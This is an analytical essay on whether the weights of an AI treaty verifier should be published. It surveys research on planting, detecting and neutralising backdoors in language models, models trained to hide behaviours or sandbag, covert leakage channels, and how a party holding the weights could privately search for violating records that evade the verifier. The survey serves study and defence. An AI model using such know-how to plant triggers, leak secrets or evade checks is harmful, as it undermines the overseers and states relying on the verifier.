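# Should the weights of a treaty verifier be published?

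## The verifier, its two users and the dispute over its weights

A treaty verifier is an AI model that reads records which one state keeps secret and reports to another state only whether those records comply with an agreement. No known treaty uses one. Arms control has long had a problem: a state can often prove that it is complying only by showing a rival things it would rather hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements it examines. A verifier that both states trusted would avoid the trade-off, because the rival would learn whether the records comply without seeing them.

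Whether both states could trust it depends in part on a practical matter that sounds dull: who gets a copy of the model. The inspected state, the host, would like one, because it is about to feed its secrets to the thing. The inspecting state, the inspector, has reason to refuse, because a host that owns a copy can practise on it. (Writers on AI treaties often say "prover" for the host and "verifier" for the inspector. Below, the verifier is always the model.)

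### One check at the host's data centre

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train AI models on data that could help someone build biological weapons. One state, the host, runs a large data centre. Its records of what ran there contain business secrets and perhaps military ones, so it will not let staff from the other state, the inspector, read them. Instead, devices on the cables compute fingerprints of all the traffic, and the inspector receives only these. Months later, the inspector picks some of the fingerprints at random. The host must then bring the matching records to a sealed room on its own site, where the verifier reads them. The records the host hands over in one check are the submission. The verifier may output only the verdict, "compliant" or "not compliant".

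The verifier can return "not compliant" for an innocent submission, which is a false alarm, or "compliant" for a violating one. The chance that a violating submission is judged compliant is the evasion probability, and most of the argument about the weights is about this probability.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the cable devices, which tap every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. An auditor can later demand the underlying data for checks in a privacy-preserving facility. The proposal supplies only raw evidence and leaves judging compliance to a later step, which is the verifier's job.

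The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone can compute from a file. In practice, nobody can recover the file from the hash or find a different file with the same hash. Handing over the hash therefore commits the host to the file without revealing it, which is why the hash is called a commitment. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a small example, in which a punched card stores a warhead's radiation signature. The card holds 512 bits: 288 for the signature, 208 that the host fills as it pleases, and 16 that catch reading errors. The inspection machine displays the card's hash when the two sides first accept the card, and again at each later inspection. If the host changed a single hole, the hash would change too. Without the 208 filler bits, the inspector could hash one plausible signature after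 another until one matched.

In the data centre, the host cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspector picked. It can still decide what the records look like before they reach the taps, so any cheating has to happen then.

Random sampling can detect rare violations with relatively few checks. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for rival states. According to the draft's tables, if 1 per cent of records are violations, checking 300 records at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming that a check never misses a violation. If nine in ten violating records pass the check, that chance falls to about 26 per cent. (The second figure is not from the draft; it is calculated as 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^300.) If the host has found a style of record that always passes, more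 checks do not help.

The verifier is a neural network stored as a file. It turns an input into an answer using millions or billions of stored numbers, called weights. The weights and the architecture, the plan for combining them, together determine everything the model computes. Someone who has the weights has white-box access, which means they can run the model on their own computers, on any input, as often as they like, and look at every intermediate number. Someone without the weights can see only the model's verdicts, if that, and may use a surrogate instead, a model of their own that they hope resembles the real one. An input that misleads the surrogate sometimes misleads the real model too, which researchers call transfer.

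Training sets a model's weights, and fine-tuning, a short further round of training, can change the model's behavior for a small fraction of the original cost. A state could therefore start from a public model and adjust it in private. It could also publish only a hash of the weights, which would let the host confirm that every inspection uses the same model but not learn how that model behaves.

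### Certification, authentication and the nuclear habit of openness

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem with warheads. A warhead's gamma rays reveal secret details about it, so no owner will let a rival record them. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier consists of equipment and procedures that withhold the secret data and release only an agreed result.

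*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a report from a task force of US government experts, defines certification as the process by which the host assures itself that the system will not divulge classified information. It defines authentication as the process by which the monitoring party gains appropriate confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the item. Marleau (2015) uses nearly the same definitions in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories for a meeting in Beijing, and asks in an aside how anyone can trust digital code at all. Marleau expected the host to want to own the computer and vet it thoroughly, which leaves the inspector wondering whether the code does what it should.

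Certifying an AI verifier means ruling out that its weights make it leak secrets. A one-word verdict carries at most one bit, but a model could make that bit depend on a secret unrelated to the treaty, and over many checks the bits add up. The model might also contain a hidden trigger, an input pattern that sets off behavior its builder planted. Authentication means assuring the inspector that the verdict is true and comes from the agreed model, run on the records that the host committed to.

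The nuclear specialists' answer to both worries was to open the design to everyone. In Kouzes and colleagues' scheme, the barrier keeps classified data from the inspector but allows "complete knowledge of the data processing". Software must come as source code or be a mass-market product, and someone must show that the program in the machine matches that source. They even prefer an older processor to a better new one, because it has fewer features to check. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), also from Sandia, lists the availability of all source code first among the basic principles.

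Tolk warns that performance tests will not find a "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the equipment behave well in tests and give altered results in use. Someone therefore has to read the design, which must be simple enough for a person to understand. Inspectors can also pick copies at random and take them apart in their own laboratory, but this helps only if they can understand what they find.

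This norm is hard to apply to a learned model. In nuclear verification, openness is valuable because an expert can follow the code line by line. Nobody can follow several billion weights that way, even when all of them are published, though how much an audit could still establish is a separate question. In their guidelines, Kouzes and colleagues call for simple, concise software without extraneous functionality, and a large language model is far from that.

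The risk of openness also depends on who is reading the design. In the "host supply" case that Kouzes and colleagues discuss, the host provides the machine and the inspector studies the design to catch hidden features. Openness poses no risk to the inspector here, because the host, who might cheat, already knows the design. If the inspector builds the verifier instead, the party asking to see the design is the one that might cheat, so openness does carry a risk for the inspector.

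The norm also has a weaker record than its prestige suggests, even for machines far simpler than a language model. Glaser and colleagues judged in 2020 that no information barrier had yet been successfully authenticated, mostly because inspectors could not establish enough trust in the hardware and software. They note that the United States once certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no means of authenticating it. Glaser and colleagues' judgement probably still stands, at least for unclassified work. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, in *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, report on a later Sandia project and still see the main difficulty as building a barrier that an inspector can authenticate. Cankaya, in 2026, reviewed three decades of attempts to build electronics that both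 sides trust and concluded that they had failed for anything beyond extremely minimal chips.

### A model as trusted third party

Several authors have nonetheless proposed that a model could be the neutral go-between. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) starts from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Cryptographers can solve this exactly, but they have no practical protocol for a question like "does this company handle its customers' data carelessly?", because nobody can write it as a fixed calculation. The paper proposes that the two parties instead agree on a model, a prompt, and the allowed inputs and outputs, then run the model in an environment that neither can tamper with. It calls this a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

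It needs three properties:

- **Statelessness:** the model retains nothing from the data it processes.
- **Explicit information flow control:** the paths by which data may enter and leave are fixed in advance, and the users can check that the right model, prompt and constraints are in force.
- **A trustworthy and capable model:** it can do the task and behaves as the parties expect.

One of their examples closely resembles the treaty case. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores private user data unsafely, and the business wants to keep its secrets. Both approve the model and the prompt. The model reads the code and the database and can output only "YES" or "NO".

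Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that all three properties are only partly achievable today and that the resulting guarantees are heuristic, weaker than a cryptographic proof. In a small test, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random graphs with proposed colourings and asked whether each colouring was correct, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. Overall accuracy was 35 per cent, and 17 per cent of the model's approvals were wrong. Wrong approvals are the error that matters for a treaty, because a cheating host would be trying to obtain one. The model dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

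That paper raises points on both sides of the dispute over weights but does not reconcile them. It expects the environment to be built on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shut out the rest of the machine and sign a statement, called an attestation, about the code running inside. It notes that full attestation in practice restricts users to open models, whose weights are public. It later adds that open models would let adversaries construct misleading inputs efficiently and offline, and so "may not be preferred". It also sketches a compromise in which a public model examines private code or a private model and vouches for it, but claims only a "soft guarantee" for this arrangement.

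*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) presents a working prototype of the idea. The system hashes the weights once, which takes about a minute for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, hashes each private input, and signs a statement that this model produced this output from this input. This is useful for a treaty because it ties a verdict to a committed model and a committed submission. A regulator can compare the hash with the expected one without reading the private input.

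They also attacked their own prototype. On a task where one party asks questions about another's confidential document, adversarial questions made two of the three unprotected models reveal protected details every time. Extra training and a second model that screened the answers cut the rate to between 1 and 3 per cent. This is encouraging for the host, but the figures count only details that an automatic detector had marked as sensitive, and the guarantees are empirical. Side-channel attacks on the secure hardware (reading secrets from timing or power use, for instance) are also out of scope, apart from one timing leak that the researchers closed by padding all answers to equal length. The results are less useful to the inspector, because the attack success rates measure leaked secrets, not how often the party supplying a document could make the model give a false answer.

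The prototype also assumes that every party trusts the chip maker. Cankaya thinks rival states will not, and proposes a draft architecture that does not depend on that trust. Its taps are kept simple by design and only compute hashes. The complicated work happens in a small auditing room, perhaps three server racks, which receives the inspector's requests over a one-way link. Each state brings computers it trusts, and the two sets rerun the sampled work and check each other's results. Only a disclosure in an agreed format leaves the room. It passes through host-controlled equipment that strips out any signal hidden in the light or the timing, and a copy returns to the inspector's device, which checks that the message is unchanged.

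The draft does not prescribe the inspection software, the part that would be the verifier, or the criteria it should use. Some rules need only a lookup, such as whether a deployed model is on an approved list. Others need judgement about what a computation was for. "Inspector agents", AI systems that read the evidence, would make those judgements, because keyword matching tends to fail against an opponent trying to defeat it. The room would stay programmable so that newer software could screen old records again.

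If the inspection software is a model and the host's own computer must reproduce its verdict as a cross-check, the weights have to be on a computer that the host built. That computer could perhaps be sealed too, but the host would then trust it less. An architecture that does away with mutually trusted chips therefore seems to favour publication as a side effect, although this is an inference from the design. Having the weights would also give the host the best possible replica of the verifier. The same draft points out that an attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas of the system and then use only the attacks that proved reliable.

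### What the two sides disagree about

Nobody minds publishing how the detector of Glaser and colleagues works. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy bands, and compares each band's count N with the value T stored on the punched card by adding up (N − T)²/T over the bands. The item passes if the total stays below a threshold, 30 in their example. A genuine item exceeds 30 in about 0.1 per cent of measurements, which is the false-alarm rate. The host knows the whole rule and, because it made the card, the 12 secret values too. That knowledge alone doesn't get a fake warhead through, because the host must still produce an object that gives off gamma rays in the right proportions, and how hard that is depends on physics.

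A learned model offers no such assurance. Its rule for telling violating records from innocent ones is an approximation learned from examples, and it will misclassify some records. A host that has the weights can use a computer to search for such records privately, for as long as it likes, without risking a failed inspection. The host can also alter records much more easily than it could alter plutonium.

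Nuclear specialists worry about spoofing too, so the contrast is easy to overstate. Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that passive detectors can be defeated, though they say this is harder than it looks, and that a host might conceal radiation sources near the equipment to throw off its calibration. They see the detector as a first layer, with more involved measurements to follow on some items. Padilla and colleagues go further and call robustness against spoofing key. Their own barrier uses machine learning to identify weapons-grade material with over 90 per cent accuracy, but that figure does not measure how well it would resist a determined cheat. Publishing a detector's rule is therefore not always harmless, but it is tolerable where physics makes faking difficult. The question for an AI verifier is whether anything makes faking similarly difficult.

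In the literature on AI treaties, Harack and colleagues come closest to stating the dispute. They generally recommend building the verification machinery in the open while keeping at least some of the test content secret, since a state that knows the test can prepare for it. A learned verifier falls under both parts of this recommendation, because it is part of the machinery that handles the host's secrets and its weights are also the test. Their appendix on checking a state's training code describes the same problem. The host may refuse any evaluation that would expose important secrets, so the inspector has to convince it that the evaluation is reasonable. The surest way is to reveal the evaluation code, but the host could then submit code that passes the checks while defeating their purpose. They expect the two sides to go back and forth over this and say it is unclear where the process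 would end.

Both sides of the dispute over the weights accept that the host must be able to certify the verifier and the inspector to authenticate it. Let p(open) be the probability of evasion when the host has the weights, and p(closed) the probability when it does not. The inspector's loss from publication is p(open) − p(closed). The host gains whatever an audit of the weights can establish about leaks and hidden triggers. If a surrogate is nearly as useful as the real verifier for planning evasion, the difference is small and secrecy protects little. If audits can establish little, publication reassures the host less than it hopes. Both could be true at once. Compromises, such as showing the host most versions of the verifier and holding some back, are meant to allow a usable audit with a smaller increase in evasion.

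None of these sources settles the matter for an AI verifier. The nuclear documents were written for machines with readable rules, the trusted-model papers mostly report tests for leaks, and Harack and colleagues leave the outcome open. Nobody appears to have measured p(open) or p(closed) for a model that reads treaty records.

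## What the host can and cannot find by auditing the weights

A copy of the weights does little to protect the host against leaks, because the host can limit leaks without knowing anything about the model. It helps against hidden triggers, though the tools that search for them have a mixed record. With a copy, the host can also run the verifier on its own records before the inspector asks for any, which is simpler and more useful.

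### How much a verdict can leak

Even if the inspector has built the verifier to smuggle out secrets and nobody can tell this from the weights, the inspector still receives only verdicts. If each verdict can take k values, n verdicts can form at most k^n different sequences, so they carry at most n·log2(k) bits. A thousand yes/no verdicts therefore carry at most 1,000 bits (125 bytes), which is too little for a weapon design but enough for three 256-bit encryption keys.

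The two states can lower this ceiling by limiting how often the verifier may accuse. Say they agree that a run of 1,000 checks stops at the third "not compliant" verdict, after which people take over. The run can then end in 166,667,501 ways: one with no accusation, 1,000 with one, 499,500 with two and 166,167,000 with three. The base-2 logarithm of that total is 27.3, so the whole run carries at most about 27 bits. (These figures, and the others on leaks below, are plain counting and come from no source.)

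Twenty-seven bits are still enough to single out one patch of about three square kilometres anywhere on the Earth's surface, which might be all that a rival wants to know about a hidden site. But the verifier can send most such messages only by falsely accusing the host, and an honest host would notice. The limit also has a drawback, because if an honest verifier raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks, an innocent host will still reach the third accusation in about 8 per cent of runs.

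All this assumes that only the verdict gets out. If the inspector can also see when the verifier crashes or declines to answer, each check has three outcomes and the ceiling for 1,000 unlimited checks rises to 1,585 bits. If a verdict can arrive at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, the timing adds 10 bits per check, or 10,000 bits over 1,000 checks. Written explanations can carry even more per check, since a 100-word text drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can carry about 1,560 bits, more than all 1,000 verdicts together.

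The states have to close each of these channels separately. They can release every verdict at a fixed time, count a failure to answer as one of the two verdicts, and show explanations only to the host. If the inspector insists on reasons, having the verifier choose from a menu of 16 would leak up to 4 bits each time. Shumailov and colleagues also warn of leaks through power use and electromagnetic emissions. Their ideal machine sits in a Faraday cage, loses its memory whenever it is switched off, and is shown by radiography to match its blueprints. Wiping the memory matters because a model that remembered earlier checks could use its few bits to leak the most valuable secret it had read in any of them.

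None of these measures requires the weights, since they all concern the box around the model. The main argument for giving the host a copy is therefore that it could look for hidden triggers, usually called backdoors. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model and found it free of known backdoors.

### Who could set off a hidden trigger

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in a model and later sends it an input that contains the trigger. A treaty inspector can't send that input, because the host writes the submission and its hash fixed the contents months earlier. An inspector that planted a trigger would need some other way to get it into the submission.

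Someone planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that the host's data already contains. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampered AI systems, describes a hypothetical coding model that writes flawed code only when it sees signs of an American software project, such as particular comment conventions or naming styles. The victim sets off the trigger by doing its normal work. A verifier could react in the same way to the host's language, its file formats or the name of one of its laboratories. The report also describes a passphrase that insiders slip into the target's files, and a two-part trigger that stays dormant unless both parts are present.

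The inspector could also hide a password in the choice of which records to sample. If the verifier reads ten records together and the inspector picks them from a thousand, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible selections, or about 78 bits, which is enough to encode a password. Having the verifier read each record alone would remove most of this freedom, as would drawing the sample by a lottery that both states control.

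An inspector that set off a trigger would want a false accusation, as a pretext for demanding more access or leaving the treaty. A false pass helps only a host that is cheating. Such a host writes the records, so it could easily set off the trigger, but it would first need some influence over the training.

That influence could be slight. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at Anthropic, the AI company, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a security researcher who put text into public code repositories and was able to bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 after it trained on that text. If the verifier starts from a public model trained on the open web, either state may have planted a backdoor in it, so the inspector also has reason to want an audit.

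### What a copy lets the host check

The simplest use of a copy is to confirm that the sealed room is running the agreed model. Comparing hashes helps, but a hash covers only the file. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from nuclear inspection equipment, in which a cheating host alters a software library that the measurement program calls, leaving the program's own hash unchanged. Between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the inspection, the machine counts a random tenth of the gamma rays twice, so a warhead missing a tenth of its radiating material looks complete.

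The proposed remedy is to compare the machine's behaviour before and after the host has had it. The inspector runs the clean machine through a secret random series of settings, including false clock times, and records the outputs. Afterwards, the inspector replays the series and looks for differences. In a laboratory demonstration with one detector, this method caught both kinds of tampering tested.

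The same test should work better on a neural network, because engineers can set one up to give the same answer to the same input every time, whereas radioactive decay is random. A host with a copy of the network can rerun each submission on its own computers and compare the result with the official verdict. If they differ, the sealed room probably ran something else, although differences in how chips round numbers might explain an occasional mismatch. A host without a copy has to trust whatever machine reports the hash.

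A copy also lets the host test the verifier before an inspection. The inspector can only sample records that exist, and the host has all of them, so it can run every record through the verifier and see whether any innocent one comes out as "not compliant". If the host's data contains a trigger for a false accusation, this test will expose the effect, however well the builder hid the cause in the weights. Even without understanding the trigger, the host can take the record to the inspector and dispute the model before anyone makes an accusation.

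A dry run can't cover records that the host has yet to produce, combinations that arise only when the inspector samples, or behaviour that depends on something outside the record, such as the date. A large data centre might also produce too many records to test them all, but the host can test a random sample. If N innocent records produce no false alarm, the host can be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/N, or three in a million for a million records. Nobody seems to have tried any of this with a treaty verifier, but the reasoning doesn't depend on how the model works inside. The inspector can object that a cheating host would learn from the same dry run which of its violating records pass.

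### How well audits find planted behaviour

Where its own records don't help, the host has to look for patterns it can't guess, and plain testing finds a few of them. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares repeating the same prompt with feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts in a loop. On six backdoored models, the loops hit a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds and the repeated prompt in 0.83 per cent, but neither method found anything in one of the six. On clean models, the loops gave 2 false positives in 1,185 rounds and the repeated prompt gave none in 1,200. A host with the weights could run millions of such rounds in private, but they would still miss a trigger that never comes up in the model's own output.

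Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a more directed search, which needs the weights. It relies on three signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, often including the trigger. When the trigger appears, the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes nearly fixed. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text, cuts it into candidate strings and ranks them by these signs, without knowing in advance what the trigger is or does. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, and treats this as the result to improve on.

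Microsoft notes that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. "Not compliant" is such a response, but a verifier that gives only two answers has nearly fixed output even without a trigger, so a fixed response might not be useful evidence of one. Triggers that depend on context are a bigger problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss them, and an inspector would want this kind of trigger because the host's ordinary data could set it off.

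A small experiment suggests that the warning is justified. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that activates when the user writes obsessively about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, rather than when a fixed phrase appears. The researchers drew 512 free samples from the backdoored model to see whether they would reveal its training data. Only one sample was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment tested only the scanner's premise, and only on one backdoor.

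Khilar's own method subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the suspect fine-tuned model, without running the suspect model. It then checks whether the early layers have changed unusually for each word fragment in the vocabulary, judged against a handful of clean fine-tunings of the same base model. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked fragment belonged to the real trigger, and the method flagged none of six clean models.

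A result of zero in six is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 39 per cent. Khilar worked alone, on an artificial task, with models of around half a billion parameters or less. Khilar quotes TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, as finding that reading weights "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The host would also need the base model for comparison, which is easy to get if the inspector started from a public one.

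Khilar then trained the model against the statistic, as an attacker who knew it could. The method recovered no triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. This weakness matters more in a treaty than in most settings. A company that scans a downloaded model may face a careless attacker, but a state that builds a verifier for its rival will know every published scanner and can test the verifier against each one.

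A planted behaviour may have no trigger phrase. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It did so in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with its best extra tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the model under test to continue.

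Tools that read the model's internals, which most clearly need the weights, did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Across all tools, the average success rate on the hardest group was 22.2 per cent. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But every model in the test had something to find, so the experiment could not measure a false-positive rate.

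One of the 14 behaviours resembles what a host would fear. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everybody else. The investigator rarely noticed this in chat, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A host could use the same method to look for a verifier that treats the host's records differently from anyone else's.

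Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known planted behaviour, and trained a small add-on to the weights to make the copies report their behaviours. The investigator with this add-on scored 59 per cent on AuditBench, the best result so far but barely above the 58.0 per cent that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool.

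They also tested the add-on with two models that underperform on purpose, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. The add-on reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of answers, against 15.8 per cent for models without the behaviour. That would give a host reason to suspect a verifier but not to reject it. Merrill and zekem have since reported, in *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)*, that someone who controls a model's weights can defeat this tool without changing the model's observable behaviour.

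The host can also monitor the model's internals while the model reads a record, which seems to work better than searching for the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that recognised when a model was misbehaving, even when the trigger was unknown, with a score above 99 per cent on a scale where 50 is guessing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 94 per cent on the same scale for every method tested on a simple trigger. When the trigger was a fact about the user (being a software engineer), two older methods did no better than guessing, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect.

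In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. They could use internal features to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch.

If a search finds a string that makes the verifier misjudge a record, the host has good reason to reject the verifier, but usually not proof of cheating. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a search of backdoored models returned mostly garbled strings unrelated in meaning to the planted triggers, yet their success rate was on average less than 5 per cent lower than the triggers'. Models without backdoors also misjudge some odd inputs, so a garbled string that works is weak evidence of the builder's intentions.

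How much a clean audit should reassure the host depends on how often such audits catch backdoors. Suppose the host initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the inspector has planted something. If the audit catches 36 of 41 backdoors and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3 per cent. At the 22.2 per cent success rate of AuditBench's hardest group, it falls only to about 8 per cent. These figures apply Bayes' rule to the published rates and assume that the inspector did not prepare for the audit. Such audits take work, so a host with many versions of a verifier to check would probably audit a random few.

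### Backdoors that no audit can find

Better tools might raise these rates, but cryptographers have proved that no practical tool can succeed for certain kinds of model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can flip the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one.

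Their broadest result is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier without being detected by an auditor who can only test the model. The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks the fine detail of the input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models disagree. Testing alone therefore cannot rule out such a backdoor, which is an argument for letting the host see the weights.

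Their results against an auditor who has the weights are narrower. They cover a simple learning method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and they assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Within those limits, a trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that go into it. The auditor cannot detect the tampering, even with access to the weights, the data and those random numbers. For such a model, an open training record would not reassure the host unless both states helped draw the random numbers.

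Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend the result to any training method, but they need more assumptions. They assume that honest builders also put their finished networks through indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program while preserving what it does. They also assume that this technique is secure and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. For language models, they also need a steganographic function, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical". A host can easily defend against these backdoors by refusing any verifier whose builder has obfuscated it.

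The most recent proof, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks with whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution as weights without a backdoor, so the auditor can do hardly better than guess which kind it has. Anyone with the backdoor's key can turn any input into a distant one that the network treats as nearly identical. In a verifier, that could make a violating record look innocent to the network.

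Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise one of the 2022 constructions because its backdoor gives its owner no special power. They note that someone without the key can find misleading inputs more effective than those the key provides.

Large language models don't have a fixed random first layer, so the 2026 theorem does not cover them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend undetectable backdoors to modern networks, but it acknowledges that the formal proofs do not directly apply and offers a conjecture instead. The theorems so far prove that undetectable backdoors are possible in some kinds of model, but they don't establish how common such backdoors are. They are consistent with a scanner that catches 36 of 41 backdoors that researchers planted by ordinary training.

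Khilar attributes to Kaneko an argument that ordinary training can't produce undetectable backdoors. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from poisoned examples, the argument goes, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct that trigger. If this is right, it would help an inspector who worries that the host slipped documents into public training data. It would help the host much less, because an inspector that builds the verifier can set the weights however it likes.

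An inspector with the key to an undetectable backdoor couldn't use it, because the key has to be applied to the input and the inspector can't change the host's records. In Goldwasser and colleagues' main example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The customer writes the application, just as the host writes the submission. The theorems therefore fit the case of a host that helped to build the verifier and wants false passes.

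The inspector could only hope that the trigger pattern turns up in the host's records anyway, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that a backdoor is undetectable only if the inputs that trigger it are vanishingly rare in ordinary data. A trigger common enough in the host's records to be useful to the inspector is also common enough for a dry run to expose. A trigger too rare for a dry run to expose will almost never fire, unless the inspector has an insider or can create the pattern through its choice of samples. The papers do not discuss treaties, so this is an inference from their definitions. If it holds, undetectable backdoors threaten the inspector more than the host, and the inspector should be wary of any verifier that the host helped to train.

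### Disabling a trigger without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that users try to neutralise backdoors instead of detecting them. One method is to train the model a little further, which may disrupt any backdoor it contains. They show that their signature-based backdoors can survive this, but results on ordinary backdoors are better. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting the success rate of triggers from 95–99 per cent to under 1 per cent, without knowing the triggers and with little damage to the model's fluency. Another variant left a success rate of 1 to 4 per cent and did noticeable damage. Cruder repairs can fail. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the scan had read, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

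Retraining a treaty verifier to remove a hidden trigger changes its weights, so the old hash no longer applies and both states have to accept a new file. A host that did the retraining alone could plant a trigger of its own, and an inspector could leave its existing one in place. The two would therefore need to run an agreed procedure together, then measure again how often the verifier misses violations, since fluent output is a poor guide to that rate.

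The other method adds random noise to the input. The sealed room would check the record's hash, make several slightly altered copies, run the verifier on each and take a majority vote. This could break up a trigger made of one odd string. But Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee requires knowing roughly how large a change the backdoor makes, and an adversary who knows the noise can design a backdoor that survives it.

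The method is harder to use on text. Changing one digit or gene name could turn a compliant record into a violating one, so the noise might cause wrong verdicts. The noise also would not remove a trigger that runs through the whole record, such as the host's language.

A change to the procedure may do more than either method. Banerjee and Aarne include among their defences an approach called AI control, which means blocking the harm a system could do, since nobody may ever be certain about the system itself. In a treaty, a "not compliant" verdict could lead to a second check, by a separately built model or by people under agreed rules, before it counted as an accusation. That would limit the harm from any false-accusation trigger, even an undetectable one. It would not catch false passes, because nobody would recheck a record that had passed. To catch those, the states would also have to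 send a random share of the passing records to the second check, and the host would have to reveal more of its secrets.

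## What the host can do with a copy of the verifier

A host with a copy of the verifier can test records of a violation as easily as innocent ones. For example, a host that wants to train a model on forbidden data can prepare the data in several forms and run each one through its copy before any of the data crosses a cable, where the taps would hash it. The host can then use a form that passes. If none does, it can drop the plan, and nobody outside learns that it tried.

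A host with a copy of the verifier can privately test drafts of a violating record until one passes, and this may work even if the verifier is strict. Suppose the verifier catches 99 per cent of violating records, and each new draft has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing. Then the host has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one draft that passes within 300 tries, and is almost certain to find one within 1,000. (The formula is 1 − 0.99^n for n drafts. The example is illustrative and not taken from a source.) In practice, drafts of the same record resemble each other, so the host might need far more, or might never succeed. But it can also use the weights to calculate which parts of a record make it more or less likely to pass, and revise the record accordingly.

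A host with a copy of the verifier can test a record privately before submitting it. If the verifier always gives the same answer to the same input, the host will know in advance whether the record will pass. A cheating host can also use the published hash of the weights to confirm that the sealed room will run the same model it tested on. Adding randomness to the verifier makes each private test less conclusive, but the host can repeat the test many times. If a record passes 3,000 private runs in a row, the host can be 95 per cent confident that the record's chance of failing the real check is below about one in a thousand.

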